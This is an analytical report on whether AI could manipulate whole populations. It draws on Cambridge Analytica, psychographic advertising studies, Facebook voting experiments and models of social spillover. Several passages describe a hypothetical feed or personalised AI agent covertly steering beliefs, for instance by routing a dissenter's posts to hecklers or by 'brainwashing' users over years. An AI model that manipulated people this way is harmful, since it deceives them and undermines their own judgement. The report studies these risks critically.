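# Mass manipulation by AI systems compared with targeted advertising: how it could work, what it would require, and how it could be detected

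## What mass manipulation means and what it would take

Mass manipulation by AI is the use of AI systems to steer what a whole population believes or does, by methods people do not notice or do not understand. Companies and political campaigns already use software to decide which advertisements to show to whom. Much of the public knows the subject from this kind of advertising, especially from Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked for Donald Trump's election campaign. A more powerful system would keep an up-to-date model of each person and of the ties between people, try to influence both, measure the results and try again. Public debate tends to conflate whether anyone could build such a system, whether anyone has, and whether it would change people's beliefs or behavior very much.

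### Persuasion, manipulation and two related terms

Persuasion influences people openly, through reasons or feelings they can examine. A neighbour who says she wants you to fit a smoke alarm and shows you the fire service's figures is persuading you. Manipulation hides its source or aim, deceives, or bypasses a person's judgement. An estate agent who invents a rival buyer is manipulating you.

Microtargeting is choosing which message a person sees based on data about that person or a narrow group. A pharmacy chain does it when it shows ads for hay fever tablets to people who have looked up the pollen count. That isn't dishonest, though dishonest messages can be targeted the same way. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. A restaurant owner who pays twenty people to pose as ordinary diners and post glowing reviews is running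 a very small one.

Philosophers do not agree on where persuasion stops and manipulation starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys the main proposals. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits a doctored news feed but misses nagging and guilt trips, which people notice. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, or to feel fear or guilt that the situation does not warrant. Peer pressure needs no trick, so some writers also count pressure short of coercion as manipulation. The definition given above includes hidden influence and trickery but excludes pressure alone, which is a drawback because a feed can also apply pressure.

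Framing is a harder case. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, without mentioning the 10% fatality rate, has said nothing false, but some evidence suggests that more patients will then agree to it. Defenders of such nudges reply that the surgeon has to frame the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man on a packed subway car who cannot avoid bumping into people, which hardly excuses him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. A company that ranks posts could use the surgeon's defence, since some post has to come first, but the same objection would apply.

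Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether advertising is manipulative. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire", while Michael Phillips, who collected the empirical evidence in 1997, concluded that some advertising manipulates but that critics vastly overestimate its power. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission followed with guidelines, which the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* describes as non-binding. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines treat personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative" so long as it avoids subliminal, deceptive or exploitative techniques. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a system engaged in lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as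 reason, but it has to explain its objectives and how it works. The same message may therefore be lawful or prohibited depending on whether the recipient knows what the system is for. The ban can apply even where no human intended to deceive.

### How an advertisement reaches a person

Aldermere is an invented town with 20,000 adults, who will vote in ten weeks on whether to sell the public waterworks. The company that hopes to buy the waterworks begins its campaign for a yes vote with ordinary advertising on a social media platform.

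The water company first describes an audience, such as adults in Aldermere's postcodes, perhaps only homeowners or people who resemble those already on its mailing list. It supplies a few advertisements, including one about lower bills and one about leaking pipes, and tells the platform what it will pay for, such as a click. When a resident opens the app and a slot comes up, the platform's software estimates the chance that she will react to each competing advertiser, and an auction multiplies that estimate by the advertiser's bid. If the water company bids $2 a click and the software puts the chance of a click at 3%, the slot is worth 6 cents to the company. A shoe shop that bids $1 with a 5% chance comes to 5 cents and loses. Real auctions add refinements, such as a score for the quality of the advertisement, and the winner often pays less than its bid. The software uses the result, whether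 or not she clicks, to adjust later estimates slightly, and the company moves its money towards whichever advertisement draws more clicks.

This is already a feedback loop, and for shoes it works well enough. What it optimises, though, is the click. Write *p(m)* for the chance that a resident votes yes after seeing message *m*, and *p(0)* for the chance that she votes yes without it. The water company cares about the difference:

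*p(m)* − *p(0)*

The platform has estimated who will click, which may be unrelated to whose vote the advertisement would change. The residents most likely to click on an advertisement for the sale may already favour it, in which case the company would get a high click rate but no new votes. To measure the effect on votes, it would need a holdout, a randomly chosen group that does not get the advertisement, and it would need to know how both groups voted. Because the ballot is secret, it would have to rely on surveys, which are prone to error. An operator who wants to change behaviour needs to know what causes it, and a model that predicts behaviour well may not show this. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto for the quantitative study of collective behaviour, makes the general point that a flexible model may forecast well and still not identify a mechanism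 that carries over to new conditions.

### Chollet's loop

In March 2018, while Facebook was answering for the Cambridge Analytica affair, François Chollet, then an AI engineer at Google, argued that Facebook's control over what people see was a bigger problem than the data leak. He made the case in a Twitter thread, which Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) reported, and in an essay the same year. If Facebook decides over many years which news and whose political updates a person sees, and who sees that person's own updates, then Facebook, Chollet wrote, "is, in effect, in control of your political beliefs and your worldview."

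François Chollet described the mechanism in a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A company that records what people do online and controls where they get their information can build what he called a "reinforcement loop for human behavior". The company observes a person's state of mind, predicts how they would react to different content, shows them whatever pushes them in the desired direction, and observes them again. Software can do this continuously for entire populations.

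The most original part of the argument concerns a person's own posts. To strengthen a belief, the controller shows posts expressing it to people who will agree and like them. To weaken a belief, the controller shows such posts to opponents, whose attacks make the author hesitate to express it again. This requires no advertisements or false statements, and the replies come from real people. But the author cannot see how the audience was selected, and so gets a false idea of what others think. The method therefore counts as manipulation on the hidden-influence account and arguably on the trickery account, and the attacks also put direct pressure on the author.

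Chollet said that the algorithms running feeds when he spoke had no explicit political goal. They maximised engagement, which he thought harmful for other reasons. But when Fridman suggested that one could turn everybody into a Republican or everybody into a Democrat this way, Chollet agreed. He supported this very large claim with an account of how minds work (people tie political beliefs to identity, and a mind has many weak points), but he gave no measured effect.

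Chollet was also criticized for focusing on Facebook. Nautilus reported that the journalist Glenn Greenwald pointed out that Google, Chollet's employer, also exploited AI with little public oversight. Chollet replied that essentially nothing in the threat applied to Google. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, was less sure, since search engines also try to predict what a person will find engaging. In the interview, Fridman mentioned YouTube, which Google owns, alongside Facebook, and Chollet did not make an exception for it.

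### The same town, second time round

The general form of the loop is to observe people, predict how each would respond to a given action, predict how those responses would spread to others, act, observe again, and adjust. Suppose the water company in Aldermere also controls the feed where most residents get their local news.

For the first two weeks its software only collects information. From posts and replies, it estimates each resident's current leaning, how firm that leaning is, which worry lies behind it (bills, jobs, the taste of the water), and whose opinions tend to precede a change in theirs. Ruth, a pharmacist, is undecided. When she posts a mild remark in favour of the sale, the software shows it to the neighbours most likely to applaud, and her next post is firmer. Tom, a retired engineer, asks awkward questions about maintenance costs. The software shows his posts mostly to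 hecklers, and by week five he has gone back to posting about his garden. Other residents now see a lot of support for the sale and little doubt. This shifts their perceived norm, meaning what each believes most others think, even where their own opinion hasn't changed. In week six the software compares its predictions with what people now write, drops the tactics that backfired, and repeats the process.

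The choice of whom to approach also changes, because the value of acting on a person is now the change in that person plus the total change in everyone they influence. Suppose the right post would raise Ruth's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points, and each of the forty people who listen to her would then move by half a point. The post would add 0.05 + 40 × 0.005 = 0.25 expected votes. A more suggestible resident whom nobody listens to might move by 10 points, adding 0.10 expected votes. The click-based advertising system would have selected an existing supporter, which would add none.

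These figures are invented, and a real operator would find a half-point effect hard to measure. By the usual rule of thumb, an experiment that can reliably detect a half-point change in a choice that splits near fifty-fifty needs about 16 × 0.25 / 0.005² = 160,000 people in each group. The two groups together would include every adult in sixteen towns the size of Aldermere, which has 20,000 adults. The operator would have to pool that many towns and hope that they resemble one another, or learn from substitutes such as the tone of people's posts, which brings back the problem of optimising the wrong thing. Observing who agrees with whom wouldn't reliably show influence either, since friends often agree because they were alike to begin with. Kertész and colleagues list mistaking such similarity for influence among their field's past errors, and add that people change their behaviour once predictions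 about them become known.

Still, the operator does not need to be right about Ruth. Kertész and colleagues note that individuals can be unpredictable even when the population behaves regularly. A system that is wrong about most individuals could therefore be right on average. Small interventions may also have large effects through a network. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small fraction of bots, behaving at random, significantly improved how well people coordinated. But coordinating on a shared task is very different from changing a political opinion. The models in the review also usually treat artificial agents as independent, whereas an AI swarm (many AI-run accounts working towards one goal) would act together.

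### Six capabilities

An operator who wanted to run the whole loop would need to be able to do six things: observe people, model them as individuals, model their interactions, produce content, deliver it, and learn from feedback in order to adjust. Producing and delivering content are both part of acting, but they are listed separately because an operator may be able to do one without the other. This list is the report's own, made to compare the cases, and other ways of dividing the loop would work as well.

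| Capability | In targeted advertising | In the full loop |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clicks, purchases, browsing | Also what people write, whom they answer, how their views shift |
| Model of individuals | Chance of a click or a sale | Change in belief or behaviour that an action would cause |
| Model of interactions | Usually none | Who influences whom, and by how much |
| Production of content | A few versions, made in advance | Material fitted to the person and the moment |
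| Delivery | Slots won at auction | Control of a feed, or accounts and chatbots that people talk with |
| Learning from feedback | Clicks and sales, often within days | Changes in people and in those around them, over months |

Few actors have all six. A platform can observe people and deliver content to them on a scale that no outside campaign can match. An outsider with a large language model (an AI model trained on text that can write and converse) can produce content at almost no cost but must still find a way to put it in front of people. Designs also differ in which of the six they rely on. In Chollet's version, the residents write the content themselves, so the operator hardly needs to produce any.

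In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, imagines a personalised AI agent that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape all of their opinions. He thinks it would be dramatically more powerful than propaganda through TikTok. He writes that models much stronger than today's would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people" into an ideology chosen by the operator. He is chiefly concerned about authoritarian governments, but he also names AI companies as a risk, since some of them have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

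Such an agent would combine five of the six capabilities in one product. It could learn about a person, deliver content and observe the reaction in the same conversation. Amodei's passage does not include the sixth capability, a model of how people influence one another. His agent works on each person separately, and a population changes because enough of its members do. As evidence, he cites "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop around long exchanges with a chatbot, and "AI girlfriends". These suggest that current models can strongly influence some users, but they do not show how far a model could move an ordinary user towards a belief that somebody else had chosen, and Amodei gives no figure for that.

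## Cambridge Analytica and targeted political advertising

In June 2014 SCL Elections, a British company that worked mostly under the brand name Cambridge Analytica, agreed to buy personality profiles of American voters from Aleksandr Kogan. Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had built a Facebook app around a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app. Facebook then also let apps collect data on their users' friends, unless the friends had switched this off, and Facebook later estimated that Kogan's app had gathered data on up to 87 million people.

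The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened an investigation in 2017 and reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described how SCL matched Kogan's data on about 30 million American voters to its existing records by name, date of birth and location. Those records were mostly voter files and consumer data of the kind brokers sell to anyone. A combined record might include a voter's address, voting frequency, probable party preference and predicted personality. SCL used these predictions to identify groups of similar people for campaigns to target with ads.

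### What the company claimed and what investigators found

SCL claimed in its marketing material to have "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO thought this may have been an exaggeration, and the partial inventory it recovered, dated September 2015, supports this. The most detailed set held about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people. Facebook likes added 570 and personality scores another 10, but only for 30 million people. Someone who appeared in every set in the inventory would have had about 4,100 data points. The inventory is incomplete, so the real maximum may have been higher, but SCL must have had far fewer data points on most of the 230 million than on the people in the Facebook data.

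The software was ordinary too. SCL's analysts downloaded free, widely used machine-learning libraries and tested the standard models to find the combination that predicted best. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of SCL's staff doubted the predictions, and internal messages showed concern that the company's public statements didn't match what it was doing.

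None of this shows whether the advertising changed any votes. The ICO enforces data protection law, so it investigated how the company had handled people's data. It suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data in the 2016 presidential election, but it couldn't determine which data, if any, they had used in any specific part of a campaign. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it couldn't obtain the company's communications, which the British authorities had seized. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, later told the UK Parliament that the committee had never asked her office for them.

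The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica's only work relating to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU was some early work on the membership data of UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave. Kogan's data could not have been used, because the data he sold to SCL covered American voters. Parts of the press treated the ICO's letter as a general acquittal. Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope, that it answered a parliamentary committee, and that informed critics had never made the allegation that headlines said it had disproved. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty over the affair, and SCL's director Alexander Nix was banned from running a company for seven years.

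### Reading personality from likes

Psychographic targeting is microtargeting by inferred personality or values. Its best-known scientific basis is a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. The study used 58,000 volunteers with an average of 170 Facebook likes each, according to Scientific American's *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*. Many had also filled in a personality questionnaire. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing people had liked, entering 1 for a like and 0 otherwise. They compressed the many thousands of columns into 100, each representing likes that tend to go together. Then they fitted a regression to predict a person's traits from those 100 numbers and tested it on people they had left out of the fitting.

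The model predicted some traits well. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it could tell which was which about 85% of the time. It predicted personality less accurately. For extraversion and openness (roughly, a taste for new things and ideas), its scores had a correlation of about 0.4 with the questionnaire scores, and for the other main traits the figure was nearer 0.3. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and a campaign uses the predictions to divide people at the midpoint into extraverts and introverts, a correlation of 0.4 would put about 37% of them in the wrong half, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

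Kosinski, who never worked for Cambridge Analytica, told Stanford Graduate School of Business in an interview that psychological targeting was an effective tool of digital propaganda, and cited his own new experiments.

### 3.5 million people and 390 purchases

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three advertising campaigns that together reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their Facebook likes. They used a database of likes and personality questionnaire scores to calculate the average personality of the people who shared each like, then selected the likes with the most extreme averages. Liking "Stargate" was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

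For a British beauty retailer, the researchers wrote some advertisements for extraverted women and others for introverted women, and showed both sets to both audiences. They did the same for a crossword app, with openness in place of extraversion. In the third campaign, they advertised a puzzle game to one fairly introverted audience and compared a message written for introverts with the company's usual one. The abstract reports up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases, figures that Scientific American repeated. The paper also includes the counts needed to calculate the absolute effects.

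| Campaign | Response to tailored message | Response to other message | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer (purchases) | 0.015% | 0.010% | 54% | 0.005 points |
| Crossword app (installs) | 0.66% | 0.51% | 30% | 0.15 points |
| Puzzle game (installs) | 0.37% | 0.32% | 15% | 0.05 points |

The beauty campaign reached 3.13 million women and sold something to 390 of them, 238 after a matching advertisement and 152 after a mismatched one. That is one extra sale for about every 19,000 women reached, and matching made no difference to clicks. With the crossword app, the gain came almost entirely from people low in openness. Such a gain may still be useful to a retailer, since the advertisements for introverts cost £7.80 per sale among introverts and £10.41 among extraverts. The implications for an election are much harder to judge, because hardly anyone who sees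 a make-up advertisement buys the product, whereas most adults vote in a presidential election anyway. Neither the 54% nor the 0.005 points therefore carries over to votes.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that the comparison was also flawed because nobody had randomly assigned users to advertisements. Within each audience, Facebook's software chose who would see each advertisement, favouring the people most likely to respond. The matching advertisements might therefore have sold more because the software showed them to people who were more likely to buy. Some people may also have seen both kinds of advertisement.

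In *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that this can threaten field studies in general but thought it very unlikely to explain their results. The study's design partly supports them. Both kinds of advertisement went to both audiences, so neither a better advertisement nor a keener audience could by itself have produced the pattern. To produce it, the software would have had to find better customers specifically where message and audience matched.

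Seven years later, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) used data from inside the company to show how uneven delivery usually is. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook, had compared versions of a campaign without a holdout. (Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and the fifth, Brett Gordon, co-wrote the 2018 objection.) They compared the audiences on age, sex and other traits, and on the 72 numbers Meta's software uses to summarise a user. The audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a difference that matters, in 22% of these comparisons. The share was 0.16% in 3,204 tests with a holdout. Advertisers could apparently avoid the problem by giving every version identical settings and fixing where it would appear, but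 the researchers found only 20 tests set up that way.

This means skewed delivery should be expected by default in that kind of test, though it doesn't prove that delivery was skewed in the 2017 campaigns. Matching probably sold some extra make-up, but how much of the 54% was due to psychology is unknown.

### Why the gain from targeting has a ceiling

Suppose that someone ran the ideal experiment and knew exactly how each message affects each group of people. Targeting would still be limited by how differently the groups respond. The gain from it equals the average effect of the best message for each group, minus the effect of the best single message for everyone. If *w*(*g*) is group *g*'s share of the population and *e*(*m*, *g*) is the effect of message *m* on that group, then

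*gain* = Σ *w*(*g*) × max*ₘ* *e*(*m*, *g*) − max*ₘ* Σ *w*(*g*) × *e*(*m*, *g*)

In Aldermere, the invented town voting on its waterworks, half the voters are tenants and half are homeowners. Advertisement A, about lower bills, raises support for the sale by 3 percentage points among tenants and 1 point among homeowners. Advertisement B, about leaking pipes, raises it by 1 point among tenants and 2 points among homeowners. Showing A to everyone gains 2 points on average, and showing B to everyone gains 1.5. Showing A to tenants and B to homeowners gains 2.5. The water company's data and software have therefore added half a point, or 25%, to the gain from showing everyone A. If A had been the better advertisement for homeowners too, targeting would have added nothing, however much the company knew about them.

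Mistakes quickly reduce that half-point gain. If the company misclassifies a share *s* of each group, the average effect falls to 2.5 − 1.5*s*, so targeting does no better than using A for everyone once a third of people are misclassified. The company can easily find out who owns a home, but personality is harder to identify. Suppose the two groups were introverts and extraverts, and the company sorted them using a prediction that had a correlation of 0.4 with the truth. With 37% of people in the wrong group, the average effect would be about 1.95 points, slightly less than if the company had ignored personality. It could reduce the loss by targeting only the people it was surest about, which is roughly what Matz and colleagues did by picking extreme likes, but then most voters would get the general message anyway.

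The ceiling applies to a given set of messages. A campaign with more varied messages could have a higher ceiling, which is one reason for the interest in chatbots that write a new message for each person. The formula also leaves out the money a campaign saves by not advertising to people no message will influence.

### One attribute was enough

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), which MIT News summarised, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested how much real groups of voters differ in how they respond to political advertisements. They first showed video advertisements about one of two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, to more than 23,000 people in an online survey, with a control group that got only basic information. A machine-learning model used the answers to estimate which advertisement worked best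 for whom. Then they randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to a control group, the advertisement that had done best overall, a random advertisement, or one the model had picked for them.

Choosing each person's advertisement by a single attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more attributes, up to four, added no benefit. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, a co-author, concluded that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

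MIT News reports the 70% gain only as a relative figure. If the best single advertisement moved opinion by 2 points, a 70% gain would add 1.4 points, but if it moved opinion by 0.2 points, the gain would be 0.14 points. The finding about attributes damages Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch more, because many American voter files list a voter's party or make it easy to guess, so campaigns don't need a personality quiz to learn it.

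*Does Microtargeting Work?* reports a smaller experiment with an apparently conflicting result. Six days before the 2020 election, Jacobs-Harukawa showed people one of five real advertisements against Joe Biden, chosen either at random or by a model. Choosing by model had no significant effect on the sample as a whole or on partisans. Among the 586 voters who belonged to neither party and had not yet voted, it cut the share intending to vote for Biden by 7.1 points more than random choice did, which would be a huge effect. However, people were not randomly assigned to the model and random-choice groups, which took the survey one after the other, although the groups looked similar on the traits he checked.

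The measured gain from targeting also depends on what it is compared with. In Aldermere, targeting beats a random advertisement by 0.75 points but beats the best single advertisement by only 0.5. Jacobs-Harukawa attributes 98% of his effect to better matching, because the model kept showing all five advertisements about equally often. The Aldermere company would also show A and B equally often after targeting, so the same calculation would attribute the entire 0.75 points to matching, including the 0.25 points it could have gained by showing everyone A. His 7.1 points therefore don't show how much a campaign would gain over its best single advertisement.

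Many campaigns already test advertisements to find out which ones persuade voters. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers 146 experiments from a single testing company, in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 people.

### Tests in real elections

People in a survey are asked to watch an advertisement, but on a phone they can scroll past it, and the other side is advertising too. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test under those conditions before the 2020 presidential election. The study recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For a random subset, Meta replaced all political advertisements with other ones for the last six weeks of the campaign. For another group of Facebook users, Meta removed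 only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters or people resembling them. Meta collaborated on the study but could not block publication.

In the control group, the average Facebook user saw 23 political advertisements a week, 62% of them list-based. They went overwhelmingly to the party's own supporters. Of the presidential advertisements, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds. The biggest digital campaign of its time therefore used targeting largely to find donors, which doesn't fit the common picture of a campaign seeking out undecided voters with messages made just for them.

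Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on what people knew, how polarised they were, whether they thought the election legitimate, how they felt about Donald Trump or whether they voted. Many of these estimates are precise. For self-reported turnout, the data rule out an effect larger than about 0.7 percentage points. (The paper prints this as 0.0069 percentage points, but it appears to code voting as 1 and not voting as 0, which would make the figure 0.69 points.) Removing only the list-targeted advertisements was associated with a slight shift towards Trump, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. They attributed the shift to chance, partly because removing all political advertisements had not produced it.

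The result for votes is less precise than the headline finding suggests. Both parties advertised, so removing all the advertisements could leave the totals unchanged even if each side's advertisements worked. Allcott and colleagues therefore used the fact that people mostly saw their own party's advertisements, and estimated that seeing them gained the party 2 net votes per 100 people, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2. That range includes zero, but also effects that would decide a close state. The data rule out more than 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, while an earlier estimate for television is about 6. The advertisements could have been worth buying even if they had very little effect nationally. The study also covers only volunteers and the last weeks of a bitterly polarised race, when few voters were left to persuade.

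Earlier field tests are no more conclusive. Allcott and colleagues list five, including a 2012 state legislative race in the United States and a 2016 election in Berlin, and none has an estimated effect on votes as large as twice its standard error. The largest estimate by far comes from Mexican municipal elections in 2018, where the advertisements told people about the incumbents' performance. That estimate is also very uncertain, but it is consistent with the idea that advertising has a larger effect on voters who know less.

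In 2020 Acronym, a progressive American organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertising against Trump. It tested the campaign in an experiment with two million voters in five battleground states, withholding the advertisements from some of them. Overall turnout did not change. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, but both estimates were imprecise. Differences of that size can matter in a very close state, but when a campaign's whole effect is a fraction of a point, better targeting can add only another fraction.

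### Advertising leaves records

A political advertisement is fairly easy to investigate, because somebody has to buy it. Since 2018 Facebook and Google have kept public libraries where anyone can look up political advertisements, who paid for them and roughly how much. But Meta's library gives spending only in ranges, so Allcott and colleagues had to assume the midpoint of each one. The library also doesn't show which individuals were on an advertiser's list.

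A label may not protect the person who sees an advertisement. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports experiments that used British political messages from Facebook. A popup warned some participants that an advertisement might be targeted at their personality, but the targeted messages still had a persuasive advantage. Labels and ad libraries are more useful to journalists and regulators, who can compare what a campaign tells different groups.

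The EU has gone further with its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Every political advertisement must carry a label and a notice that shows who paid, how much, which election it concerns and whether the advertiser targeted it. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation completely bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions. The consent rule alone would prohibit Kogan's method, because most of the people in his data had never opened his app.

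The most visible consequence so far is that the biggest sellers have left the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Ireland and the Netherlands both held national elections that October with neither company selling political advertising. This ended much of the microtargeting, but it also meant that the two largest advertisement libraries stopped receiving new entries about it. Parties and their supporters can still post without paying, and advertisement libraries don't cover unpaid posts, whether they come from real supporters or from accounts posing as them.

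## How influence passes from person to person

Someone who sees an advertisement can persuade a friend who didn't, at no extra cost to the campaign. Researchers use the term spillover for effects on people who received no treatment themselves but are connected to someone who did. Most tests of advertising miss spillover because they only compare people who saw a message with people who didn't. If spillover is large, an operator might gain more from learning who influences whom than from learning more about each person.

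### Facebook's voting message

The best-known test took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided the adult Americans who opened Facebook that day into three groups. Just over 60 million people saw a box at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote. The box had a link to polling places, a button marked "I Voted", a count of the users who had pressed it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. About 611,000 people saw the same box without the friends' pictures, and about 613,000 saw no box.

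Some people may press a button only to look like voters, so the researchers also matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the box with faces than among those who saw no box (standard error 0.17 points). The box without faces had an estimated effect of zero, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of half a point. The researchers put the direct gain at about 60,000 votes. This is well below 0.39% of 60 million because they counted only users they could match to a voting record, then scaled up the result to cover states whose records they lacked.

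The researchers then looked at the users' friends. The average user had about 149, and the researchers classed about 10 of them as close because they interacted often with the user on the site. For each close friend who had received the box with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The other friends had no detectable effect on voting. Added up over everyone's close friends, this came to about 280,000 votes, more than four times the direct effect. Scientific American later mistakenly attributed 282,000 votes to the direct effect of 0.39 points, which applies only to the people who saw the message.

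The estimated indirect effect of 0.224 points per friend is less certain than its size suggests. When Bond and colleagues randomly reshuffled which users had received the message, chance alone usually produced per-friend effects between −0.18 and 0.17 points. The estimate lies outside that range, but the true effect could be much smaller. The researchers also thought that some of the influence probably happened face to face, where Facebook could not observe it.

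The message had an open aim and favoured no party. A platform that showed the same harmless-looking message only to one party's supporters would be favouring that party, and no user could tell from their own screen who had been left out. Bond and colleagues point out that 537 votes decided Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000.

Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election with 15 million matched users (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to the full treatment and 73.91% among those assigned to no treatment, a gap that could easily be chance. After adjustment for who had voted in 2010, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Each close friend assigned to see the message at the top of the feed added about 0.10 points. Stories further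 down the feed about friends who had voted produced no detectable spillover. The estimated totals were 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 indirect ones.

According to both experiments, most of the votes were due to friends. However, largely the same team ran both, and both concern turnout, and reminding a friend to vote is easier than changing which way she votes.

### The arithmetic of spillover

Suppose a message directly moves *D* people, each of them moves *r* others on average, each of those moves another *r*, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

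*D* + *Dr* + *Dr*² + … = *D* / (1 − *r*)

The total effect is twice the direct effect when *r* is 0.5, five times when it is 0.8, and ten times when it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the spread ends only when no one is left to influence.

In Aldermere, the best single advertisement raised support for selling the waterworks by 2 points, and perfect targeting raised it by 2.5. If *r* is 0.5, those gains become 4 and 5 points. Spillover doubles both, so it doesn't by itself favor the company with the better data. A company gains an advantage by finding people or subjects for which *r* is higher. Increasing *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, which improves the result as much as perfect targeting does, and increasing it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the multiplier. When *r* is already high, a slightly better model of interactions could therefore help the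 company more than everything it might still learn about individuals. Errors in estimating *r* also matter more when *r* is high. If the company thinks *r* is 0.9 and it is really 0.8, the campaign will achieve half of what the company expected.

Jones and colleagues calculate that for every person the message directly moved to vote, about two friends voted as a result. This figure is the ratio of all indirect votes to all direct ones, which is different from *r*. If *r* were 2, each new voter would have brought in two more, and the chain would never have stopped. The indirect votes came from close friends of everyone assigned to the message, including the majority of recipients who would have voted anyway. Someone who always votes can still press the button, mention the election over dinner and get a friend to the polls. In a pure chain, the ratio of indirect to direct votes is *r* / (1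 − *r*), which equals 2 when *r* is two-thirds.

The formula also assumes that each person persuaded has new people to influence. In a town where the same friends talk to one another, many of them will already have changed their minds or heard the argument, so the influence will fade sooner.

### A crowd of 100 people

An average such as *r* leaves out the order in which people act. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

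If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter observes that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

An operator who knew the thresholds could restart the stalled riot by persuading any one bystander to join. Two rioters are enough to bring in the two people with a threshold of 2, and everyone else follows. If the people with thresholds of 1 and 2 had both been replaced by people with a threshold of 3, the same push would produce only two rioters. The average thresholds in the three crowds are 49.50, 49.51 and 49.53, a difference too small for any survey to detect. A small push can have an enormous effect, but the operator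 may be unable to tell beforehand whether it will.

The result doesn't depend on thresholds being evenly spaced. Granovetter tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted, but just above that, nearly all 100 did. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are evenly spread. More than half of these crowds would produce one rioter or none, because they happened to include nobody with a threshold of 0 or nobody with a threshold of 1.

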